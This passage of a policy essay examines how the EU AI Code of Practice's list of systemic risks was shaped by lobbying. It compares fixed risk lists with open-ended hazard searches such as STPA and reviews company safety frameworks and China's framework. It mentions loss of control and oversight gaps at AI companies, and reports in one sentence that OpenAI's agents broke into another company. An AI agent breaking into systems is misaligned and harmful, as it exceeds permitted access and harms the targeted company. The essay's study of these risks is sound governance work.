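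Concentration of power became more prominent as the drafting went on, which counts against the view that AI companies controlled the text. The drafters removed mentions of surveillance, human agency and "single points of failures", the second draft's term for common-cause failure, but they may have done so only to shorten the text.

### What Google and Microsoft asked for

*Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German campaign group LobbyControl, drew on insider interviews and confidential lobby papers. The two groups found that Google and Microsoft had both urged EU governments, in identical wording, to make "large-scale, illegal discrimination" an optional risk. The phrase comes from the second draft, so the companies were evidently responding to it, and the third draft made the risk optional, as they had asked.

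Identical wording is good evidence that the two companies coordinated, or that both copied the same trade association. It is weaker evidence that the companies changed the drafters' minds. The papers went to national governments, and the investigation doesn't cite any drafter who gave the papers as a reason for their decisions. But according to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the drafters met representatives of those governments, so the request could have reached the drafters that way.

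The companies had a reason to want the change. Under the second draft, Microsoft would have had to consider bias in the recruitment and benefits tools that other firms built on its models. Without that entry, more of the responsibility falls on the firms that build the tools. Corporate Europe Observatory calls this shift a long-standing aim of Big Tech's lobbying.

### Access to the drafters

Model developers could attend dedicated workshops with the people who led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 15 American companies on the reported list of invitees, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations, including campaigners, academics and smaller businesses, were limited to working groups and crowded plenaries. They submitted questions in advance through an app and voted for the ones they liked. During the meetings they couldn't unmute themselves, and could react to speakers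 only with emojis. Civil society groups didn't get their own workshop until after the third draft, when the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

The Commission rejected the charge of favouritism. Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* quotes its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, as saying that all participants could engage "through the same channels". That is hard to reconcile with the Commission's own announcement, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), which promised dedicated workshops to developers and national governments but, for civil society groups, mentioned only a plan to invite them.

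A better defence is that the drafters needed to know which measures developers could carry out. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the AI Act didn't require the Commission to include civil society. BEUC, Europe's main consumer organisation, praised the drafters' openness and thanked them for the workshop in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). Google complained in January 2025 that other participants "heavily outweighed" developers. They did in the plenaries, but that mattered less to a company that also had a seat in a small workshop.

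The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped run the process. Wavestone, the lead firm, won a Microsoft "Partner of the Year" award in 2024, while supporting the Code's drafting. In June 2025 the groups complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission should have rejected firms with a commercial interest in the rules, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. They also said the Commission had failed to respond to their concerns, as Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported.

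Insiders said that the consultants collected questions, organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments. Summarising comments can influence what a drafter notices, but nobody has shown that these consultants did so in their clients' favour. The complaint concerned how the Commission awarded a contract, so even a ruling against the Commission would not explain why discrimination moved.

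### What companies failed to get

Some of the companies' other requests failed, which suggests that they did not simply dictate the Code. Project DISCO, an industry blog, objected to mandatory external assessments of models, but the final Code still requires them in most cases. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models, wanted to change the list itself. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) argued that only cyber offence was concrete enough to measure, and that loss of control was closer to science fiction. It suggested at least moving CBRN, manipulation and loss of control to the optional tier.

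| Request | Who made it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Make discrimination optional | Google and Microsoft | Granted in the third draft, partly reversed in the final Code |
| Soften the duty to check training data for copyright problems | Google and Microsoft | Largely granted in the third draft |
| Drop mandatory external assessments | Project DISCO | Mostly refused |
| Make CBRN, manipulation and loss of control optional | Hugging Face | Refused |

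Hugging Face's objection shows that the industry didn't have one preference. The company worried that small developers of open models could never prove they had properly assessed such vague dangers. Developers that already ran tests for biological weapons had much less to lose from a rule requiring those tests. The list may therefore suit large developers even where none lobbied for it.

Companies also had influence because the Code is voluntary. Meta's chief lobbyist said the company wouldn't sign without significant changes, and Google cast doubt on its participation. A civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that the drafters didn't want to give companies everything, "but enough to get them to sign". The threat had limits, since a developer that refuses to sign must still satisfy the AI Act in some other way. Torchio and Goodger report that only one of the largest companies,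 Meta, refused.

Political pressure grew at the same time. Fortune (2025) reported in March that lawmakers who had helped write the AI Act feared the Commission would weaken it under pressure from American companies and the Trump administration. The US government's letter against the Code became public in April, after the drafters had already moved discrimination, so it is a poor explanation for that change. In June, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. Yet the final text was slightly stronger on discrimination than the third draft, and its list of risks was no shorter.

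Google's *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* describes the final code as closer to Europe's economic goals "than where it began". That is a fair sign that Google was pleased with how the code changed, though the statement doesn't single out the list.

### California and New York

In the United States, companies have fought much more over duties and penalties than over which risks to list. In July 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to amend SB 1047 by removing penalties that could apply before any harm had happened and dropping a proposed state agency for frontier models. Legislators made many of these changes in August. Anthropic then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it. All three had published or promised policies on weapons and cyberattacks, the main dangers the bill named. They accepted that these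 risks were serious but didn't want to be liable for them under that law.

In his veto message, Governor Newsom criticised SB 1047 for singling out the most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them for critical decisions. His objection resembles CDT's complaint about the EU Code. A bill based on this reasoning might have covered a small model used to screen benefit claims, but SB 53 again applied only to the largest models.

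Opponents of SB 53 had more success with its definitions. One exemption they won, for public information, narrows the definition of a listed risk that companies said they took seriously, help with CBRN weapons. The bill had never listed discrimination as a route to catastrophe, so nobody had to lobby to remove it.

In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to treat developers as compliant with California's rules if they had signed the EU Code or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. California would then also be accepting the EU Code's list of risks, including any effect that lobbying in Brussels had on it.

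New York is the clearest American example of a bill losing a risk that the standard list leaves out. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered unsupervised models whose conduct would be a crime of recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The law could have applied to an AI grid controller whose mistake killed 100 people, if a human operator would have been guilty of manslaughter for the same mistake. Technology companies and their trade groups lobbied against the bill, and Governor Hochul then negotiated a replacement based on California's text, which lists only a few crimes. There is no sign that anyone objected specifically to the recklessness clause. Companies wanted the two states' rules to match, and copying California's text was enough to remove it.

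Some of the industry's money has gone into fighting regulation of the listed risks. Leading the Future, a political group, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, a law about weapons and loss of control. Spending so much to defeat such a law is hard to reconcile with the claim that companies promoted those risks as a harmless alternative to real regulation.

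### Explanations that don't need lobbyists

The drafters said that the AI Act required them to concentrate on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The second draft gives this some support, because it attributed discrimination to a model's "propensities", or tendencies, which did not quite fit the Act's definition, since that refers to capabilities. But the final Code also classes misalignment, one of the main sources of loss of control, as a propensity. The drafters seem to have read the definition more strictly for discrimination than for loss of control.

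As an explanation for the list, the Act isn't completely independent of industry influence either. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) found that technology companies had disproportionate access while legislators were negotiating the Act, and largely succeeded in weakening its rules for models like those behind ChatGPT. However, this doesn't show that companies chose the word "specific", and the drafters still had to apply the definition that legislators had passed.

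According to *Civil society's urgent warning*, the drafters' side also argued that the third draft made compliance "as easy as possible" by using a framework that "many companies are already using". The campaigners replied that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited seriously tried to address human rights and child sexual abuse. But in METR's survey, NVIDIA and Cohere named unlawful discrimination, so including it was possible.

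The second draft's selection criteria already included whether developers or scientists had shown that they could assess a risk. This gave companies influence without any lobbying, because a risk covered by their own policies in 2023 or 2024 was easier to require in 2025 than one they had ignored, which looked untried. But discrimination had met these criteria in December 2024, so the criteria alone can't explain why it was off the list by March.

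Others helped the companies draw up their lists. In July 2023 seven of the companies, including Google and Microsoft, promised the White House that their tests would give significant attention to weapons, hacking and models that copy themselves. The same promise covered "bias and discrimination". When the companies later wrote safety frameworks, most kept the national security risks and left out discrimination.

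Safety researchers had a large part in that choice. METR introduced the idea of such frameworks, and people with similar interests helped write the EU Code. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, notes that two of the nine people who led the safety working groups had helped build Britain's AI Safety Institute and another came from GovAI. But the same thirteen experts signed the first draft, which listed discrimination, and the third, which left it out, so their backgrounds can't explain why they changed their minds within four months. One of the thirteen, Rishi Bommasani, later led the study of repeated rejections at pymetrics, though he worked on the Code's transparency rules, not its risks.

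Timing may explain the omission of the other candidates better than industry preference does. Kulveit and colleagues published *Gradual Disempowerment* in January 2025, and Forethought published its report on coups in April. Drafters who relied on existing research in November 2024 would have found far more about biological weapons than about either subject. By July, the examples included concentration of power, although nothing shows that Forethought's report was the reason.

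Security agencies may also have influenced the list. In October 2023 President Biden's executive order on AI described dangerous models by three abilities: helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control. These match the standard list except that manipulation is missing. Agencies that defend against weapons and hackers can supply expertise and sometimes classified tests, and they have little reason to want surveillance treated as a catastrophe. In February 2025, a month before the Code's third draft, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. There is no evidence that this affected the drafters, but it would have made their choice look less unusual.

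The table sets these explanations against three things they would need to explain.

| Explanation | Why weapons, cyberattack and loss of control are listed | Why discrimination moved | Why the other four were never mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying over the drafts | No | Probably contributed | No |
| The AI Act's definition | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Existing company frameworks | Yes | Partly | Yes |
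| Safety researchers' priorities | Yes | No | Partly |
| Security agencies' interests | Yes | No evidence | Perhaps, for surveillance |

Lobbying probably affected how the list treated discrimination, because the request was specific, came at the right time and matched the result. But the drafters also had a legal argument that they might have accepted without the lobbying. A record of their discussions between December 2024 and March 2025 would be the best evidence of which mattered more. Torchio and Goodger report that experts in the working groups saw transparency decline around the time of the third draft, so the public knows least about that period.

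Existing company frameworks explain the standard list as a whole better than lobbying does. Companies still had a lot of influence, since developers decided which of the dangers raised by researchers and governments to include in those frameworks.

### Does talk of catastrophe crowd out present harms?

Critics have long made a broader charge, that warnings about AI catastrophe distract from the harm AI already does. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues criticised an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They said it focused on imagined risks and ignored exploited workers, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power. On this view, warning of extinction makes a company look responsible and draws attention away from the harm its existing products do, such as hiring software.

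Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this in three survey experiments, published in 2025, with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence became more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about bias, false information or lost jobs. Participants were generally more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe, whatever they had read.

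The experiments are good evidence that members of the public can worry about both. They don't show whether officials with a deadline and a page limit can attend to both. In Brussels, though, some of the people who worry most about advanced AI defended the broader list. Pour Demain and The Future Society, which both work on the safety of the most capable models, signed the open letter against demoting fundamental rights. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter that Gebru and Bender criticised, told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Commission's business-friendly approach was disproportionately benefiting Big Tech.

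Competition for attention is a more realistic worry once a regulator has to enforce the list. Torchio and Goodger think the EU's AI Office has too few staff to enforce the Code effectively, and cite Britain's institute, which has 250 employees, as an example to follow. If the Office had to check discrimination reports from every developer without hiring more staff, it would have less time to check how developers handle the risk of biological weapons.

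## Is a fixed list better than an open-ended search for hazards?

The standard list contains only risks that somebody had already described when it was written. Safety engineers in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry usually start instead by asking what could go wrong with a particular plant or aircraft, and rank the answers afterwards. This kind of open-ended search can find dangers that no list contains, but the results depend heavily on who searches and how motivated they are to find something.

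### How safety engineers find hazards

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a live cable or a stored virus. Under international standards, an organisation should first identify risks, then analyse how likely and severe each one is, and finally decide which it can accept. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) explains that the organisation should record its findings, assumptions and methods in a register so that others can check what it considered.

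The simplest methods are organised brainstorming. In a hazard identification study (HAZID), experts list whatever might go wrong, usually early in a project. The structured what-if technique (SWIFT) prompts them with words such as "timing" and "amount". A bank's engineers might have asked what would happen if AI exposed a year's worth of security flaws in a month. They might then have foreseen the outages of November 2026, which followed rushed repairs.

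Other methods are more systematic, but Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that several of them are poorly suited to frontier AI. The table lists their objections and one that Ziosi and colleagues report about fishbone diagrams.

| Method | How it works | Weakness for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and operability study (HAZOP) | Experts ask what would happen if each part of a process had "no", "more" or "less" of something, such as pressure | Assumes that every part has a clear purpose and that nobody is working against it |
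| Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) | Analysts list how each component could fail and what would follow | Misses harm that arises while every component works |
| Fault tree analysis | Analysts work back from an accident to the failures that could cause it | Needs a clear trigger, which a gradual process may lack |
| Fishbone diagram | Experts draw an event as a fish's head and its possible causes as the bones | Copes badly with feedback, such as a race between developers |

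### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is based on the theory that safety depends on how people, software and organisations control one another. Analysts look for ways that control could fail, without assuming that accidents start with a broken part. The engineer Nancy Leveson proposed the theory in the early 2000s and later wrote the standard STPA handbook with John Thomas.

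Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, tried STPA on three uses of AI: warning doctors about sepsis in premature babies, setting insulin doses, and drawing storyboards for videos. They found that its steps can be applied to AI with some adaptation.

Suppose that a national benefits agency has a language model decide disability claims, and that caseworkers must confirm every rejection. An analyst would go through four steps:

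1. Identify losses and hazards. A loss is harm to something that people value. Here, people who are entitled to money don't get it. The hazard is a state of the system that could lead to this loss, such as the agency rejecting valid claims faster than anyone corrects them. The analyst also draws a boundary around what the agency can change, which includes its deadlines but not the developer's training methods.
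2. Map the control structure. Managers give the model its rules, the model proposes decisions, and caseworkers confirm or overturn them. Managers learn about mistakes from appeals, which take 30 weeks.
3. Find unsafe control actions. For each person or system in control of something, the analyst asks whether acting, failing to act or acting at the wrong time could create the hazard.
4. Write loss scenarios, which explain why somebody might take each unsafe action.

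The last two steps could produce a table like this:

| Who or what is in control | Unsafe control action | Why it might happen |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Rejects a valid claim | Its rules require a doctor's report within 30 days, and doctors now take 40 |
| A caseworker | Fails to overturn the rejection | The file shows a missed deadline and no error |
| Managers | Extend the deadline too late | They hear nothing until the first appeals succeed |

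Nothing in this example has broken. The model and the caseworkers follow the rules, and the doctors are just busy. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) likewise says that AI can create a hazard while working exactly as its developers trained it to.

If the agency rejects 5,000 claims a week and 500 of those rejections are wrong, 15,000 people will have lost money by the time the first appeals succeed. If a separate team rechecked 100 rejections a week and phoned the doctors, it would find about ten mistakes in the first week. The analysis therefore leads to a specific safety requirement, that a team recheck rejections every week and have the power to suspend automatic rejections. Testing the model's capabilities would not have helped, because a more capable model would have applied the same deadline.

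### Searching for hazards at an AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change its software. They based the company's controls on what real developers and legislators had published.

They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. Four important duties had no named person or team in charge, including reporting incidents and deciding to pause or restrict a model. The published rules gave somebody the authority to expand a model's use before an audit, but nobody the authority to reduce it. Real companies may have assigned these responsibilities without disclosing it. The findings are still useful, and testing a model would not have revealed them.

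The study also shows two limits of open-ended methods. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts would plausibly draw a different control structure and find different hazards. They also limited their analysis to the company, because including harm to society would have made it "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements". A search with that boundary would miss gradual disempowerment, which happens almost entirely outside any one company, so the choice of boundary can exclude risks just as a list does.

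*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), by Anna Wisakanto and colleagues, starts from the AI system instead of the organisation. It adapts a method that nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of an accident. In the AI version, assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do) and ask how each could lead to harm. They trace paths forward from these features and backward from possible harms, then record their estimates, reasons and doubts in a workbook. An assessor who noted that a model could change a ministry's payroll might realise that a president could use it to stop paying judges, even though no policy lists that danger.

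Siméon Campos and colleagues (2025) combine a list with a search. Their framework, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues summarise it in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking. A developer classifies the risks researchers already know about, then looks for unknown ones through open-ended red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model cause harm but don't work from a fixed list of harms. The developer models how each risk could develop, states the maximum risk it will accept, and then pairs warning signs with the safeguards they should trigger.

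Another way to look for gaps is to describe risks by their features. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses seven, including whether anyone intends the harm, whether it comes from a model's skill or its failure, and whether one AI or several cause it. A CBRN attack is intentional and depends on a skilled model. Reversing both of those features gives accidents caused by incompetent models, which the standard list mostly leaves out. The seven features allow 192 combinations, though, so a developer would still have to rank the risks it found.

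Ziosi and colleagues list several unsolved problems with identifying risks. Developers pay more attention to what a model can do and tends to do than to how customers connect it to other systems. Engineers designed most older methods for systems with clear limits and predictable behaviour. Taxonomies of AI risk can look complete when they aren't. Much of the harm may appear only after other firms have built products on a model.

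Incident records can't fill all these gaps, and many countries don't collect them reliably. Qiao and colleagues assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing information about near misses.

### The EU Code's two tracks

Measure 2.1 of the EU Code combines the list of four specified risks with a search for others. The European Commission's text requires this search to take into account sources including literature reviews, forecasts and past incidents, along with near misses involving the signatory's own models or similar ones. The signatory must also consider relevant information from the EU's AI Office and its scientific panel.

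OpenAI's May 2026 governance framework describes a "holistic risk assessment process" that draws on the company's own research and, where appropriate, on advice from academics, industry bodies and governments. On paper, this is a serious open-ended search, but the published results are disappointing. The process identified only the four mandatory risks, and the section on identifying risks doesn't name any other risk that the company considered or explain why it rejected one.

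This document is only a public summary of the framework that OpenAI prepares under the Code, and the AI Office is entitled to see the full version. OpenAI may have considered concentration of power at length and had good reasons to dismiss it, but an outsider can't tell whether it did this or just copied the four risks from the Code.

OpenAI's definition of systemic risk may also have discouraged a wider search. Its only figures are California's thresholds for deaths and damage. OpenAI gives these as examples of severe harm, so other harms could qualify. Still, someone who starts from those figures will think of explosions and pathogens more readily than of surveillance.

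The other large signatories' published lists add little to the standard one. Google's and Anthropic's stay almost entirely within it. Cohere, which also signed the Code, lists discrimination, but it published its framework before the Code existed.

The Code gives signatories little incentive to find more systemic risks. Each additional risk means more evaluations, and the company that would pay for them decides whether the risk exists. An airline also pays to investigate a strange engine noise, but it would lose a great deal if the engine failed. An AI company might lose very little if its model helped somebody else seize power.

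### How twelve companies scored

In 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI rated the safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria based on the framework by Campos and colleagues. A score of 0% means a company never mentioned the subject, 10% that it barely acknowledged it, and 50% that it described a structured approach with important gaps.

All twelve companies scored between 0% and 10% for open-ended identification of new kinds of risk. Amazon and the Emirati company G42 suggested that red-teaming might reveal new risks, and NVIDIA wrote that it might test for "emerging risks". None of the twelve committed to a process for finding new risks.

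The table gives each company's overall score, its score for identifying risks of all kinds, and whether it scored above 10% for explaining why it left risks out.

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Above 10% for explaining exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | Yes |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | Yes |
| G42 | 24% | 17% | Yes |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | No |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | No |
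| Microsoft | 18% | 7% | No |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% | No |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | No |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% | No |
| Magic | 11% | 12% | No |
| Naver | 10% | 7% | No |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | No |

OpenAI and Meta publish criteria for including a risk, but Stelling and colleagues found that neither company explains why the risks it left out don't meet them. Cohere did explain that it left out nuclear and radiological weapons and self-replicating AI because research on them had "limited" methodological maturity and often lacked clear theories of how the harm would happen. It is odd that this explanation scored 10% or less, but the scores depend on the raters' judgement.

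The study has other limits. It rates what companies wrote, so a developer that searches thoroughly in private gets no credit. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, and Campos is an author of both the ratings and the framework they are based on. A company could reasonably disagree with SaferAI about what good risk management looks like, but the Code also requires a search for new risks.

A company that copied its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 47% for identifying risks, but no more than 10% for open-ended identification. Developers therefore have no good example in the industry to follow.

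These ratings predate Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's governance framework. OpenAI might now score slightly higher for describing whom it consults, though it still doesn't commit to looking for entirely new kinds of risk.

### What a list does better

Specialists were able to spend years developing tests for biological weapons risk because several companies needed answers to the same question. A shared list also lets a regulator compare those answers. If OpenAI and Google both assess the risk of cyberattacks, the AI Office can ask why one found more danger than the other. If each company chose which risks to assess, their reports might not cover any of the same ones.

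Duties based on a list are also easier to enforce. An official can check whether a developer has assessed all four specified risks. To show that a developer's open-ended search was inadequate, the official would have to prove that a competent search would have found something else. Under an open-ended duty, a company could also hold a two-hour brainstorming session every year, write down whatever came up and dismiss all of it.

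A fixed list goes out of date, and developers can treat it as the limit of their responsibility. A sensible approach would be to use open-ended searches to choose what goes on the list, and require every developer to test for everything on it. At present, when one company finds a danger, the others don't have to test for it.

### Lists that can grow

The EU already has a list of chemicals "of very high concern" that is open to new entries. A member state can nominate a substance, as can the European Chemicals Agency at the Commission's request. The public has 45 days to comment, and the agency usually updates the list twice a year. The list has grown from 15 substances in 2008 to more than 250 now. A company that sells a product containing more than a small amount of one of them must tell its business customers.

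A similar system for AI could let the scientific panel, a member state or a group of independent researchers nominate a risk and submit evidence for it. The Code already does part of this by requiring signatories to take account of relevant information from the AI Office. If the Office published a study of AI-enabled coups, every signatory would have to consider it, though each could still dismiss the risk.

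No developer could assess 250 AI risks in depth, so a nominated risk should at first get only a short study. The full set of evaluations should follow only if that study finds a credible route to severe harm. Reviewers should also be able to remove risks, or the list will only get longer.

Giving written reasons for exclusions would take much less work. For each risk that the Code gives as an example, a developer could publish its decision, the evidence and what would change its mind. Even a weak reason is useful if it is written down, because outsiders can check it against later events. Cohere, for example, wrote that it doubted the research on whether autonomous AI would cause real harm, and that doubt is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company. Developers might publish standard paragraphs drafted by lawyers, but outsiders could still quote those paragraphs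 to them after an accident.

The Code also requires each signatory to reassess its framework at least every 12 months once its model is on the market, or sooner if a serious incident suggests that the framework is inadequate. The signatory must consider how people are likely to use its models over the following year, and log what it changed and why. But this review covers only the signatory's own framework, so it can't add a risk to the four that every signatory must assess.

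China revises its national list every year. The standards committee TC260 published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. It divides risks into three groups. Risks inherent in the technology include bias and discrimination. Risks that arise from its use include failures that spread through groups of robots, vehicles or production lines. "Derivative" risks to society as a whole include loss of control and damage to social structure, the environment and culture.

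TC260 also grades risks partly by how widely people use a system. A mediocre model that screens millions of job applicants could therefore rank high, even though the EU Code's capability test might exclude it.

China's framework shows that a national list can include slow and social harms, but it is guidance, not law. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, described it as a yardstick for regulators in an interview republished by a Chinese-language news site (华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). A list is easier to keep broad when nobody has to assess every item on it before releasing a model. Since China's internet regulator guided the drafting, the framework is also unlikely to contain a warning about state surveillance.

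### Should institutions do the searching?

Preparing the rest of society may matter more than giving developers a better list. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect very capable models to remain widely available, and expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects. They favour a broad range of defences and see making models pursue the right goals as only one of them. They call resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, "the most neglected component today".

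Hospitals, banks and election officials know things about their own work that no AI developer does. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, describes a tool for predicting sepsis that Epic, an American medical software company, sold to hospitals. In use, it missed two thirds of cases. A hospital could find such a failure by comparing the tool's warnings with its own patients' records. The benefits agency is also better placed than the model's developer to notice that doctors' reports are arriving late.

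Governments could carry out a similar search for a whole country. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes assessing how vulnerable and resilient a country is to advanced AI, partly because pre-release model tests predict risk poorly. Assessors could check, for example, whether courts could hear a surge of appeals against automated decisions.

Resilience also helps against dangers that nobody has listed. A hospital that practises working without its AI is better prepared whether the model makes a mistake, attackers disable it or its developer goes bankrupt.

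However, institutions change slowly, as Kapoor and colleagues themselves emphasise, and this can delay defences as well as AI's effects. A company can release a model to every hospital in a country on the same day, but each hospital has to retrain its own staff. Some harms are also largely irreversible. A hospital that copes well with an engineered pandemic will still lose many patients.

An institution can also be the source of the danger. A government planning to use AI against its opponents won't look for weaknesses in its own plan, and may undermine the courts and election officials who would resist it. The developer of the AI models it uses may then be one of the few organisations able to notice the plan and withdraw access in time.
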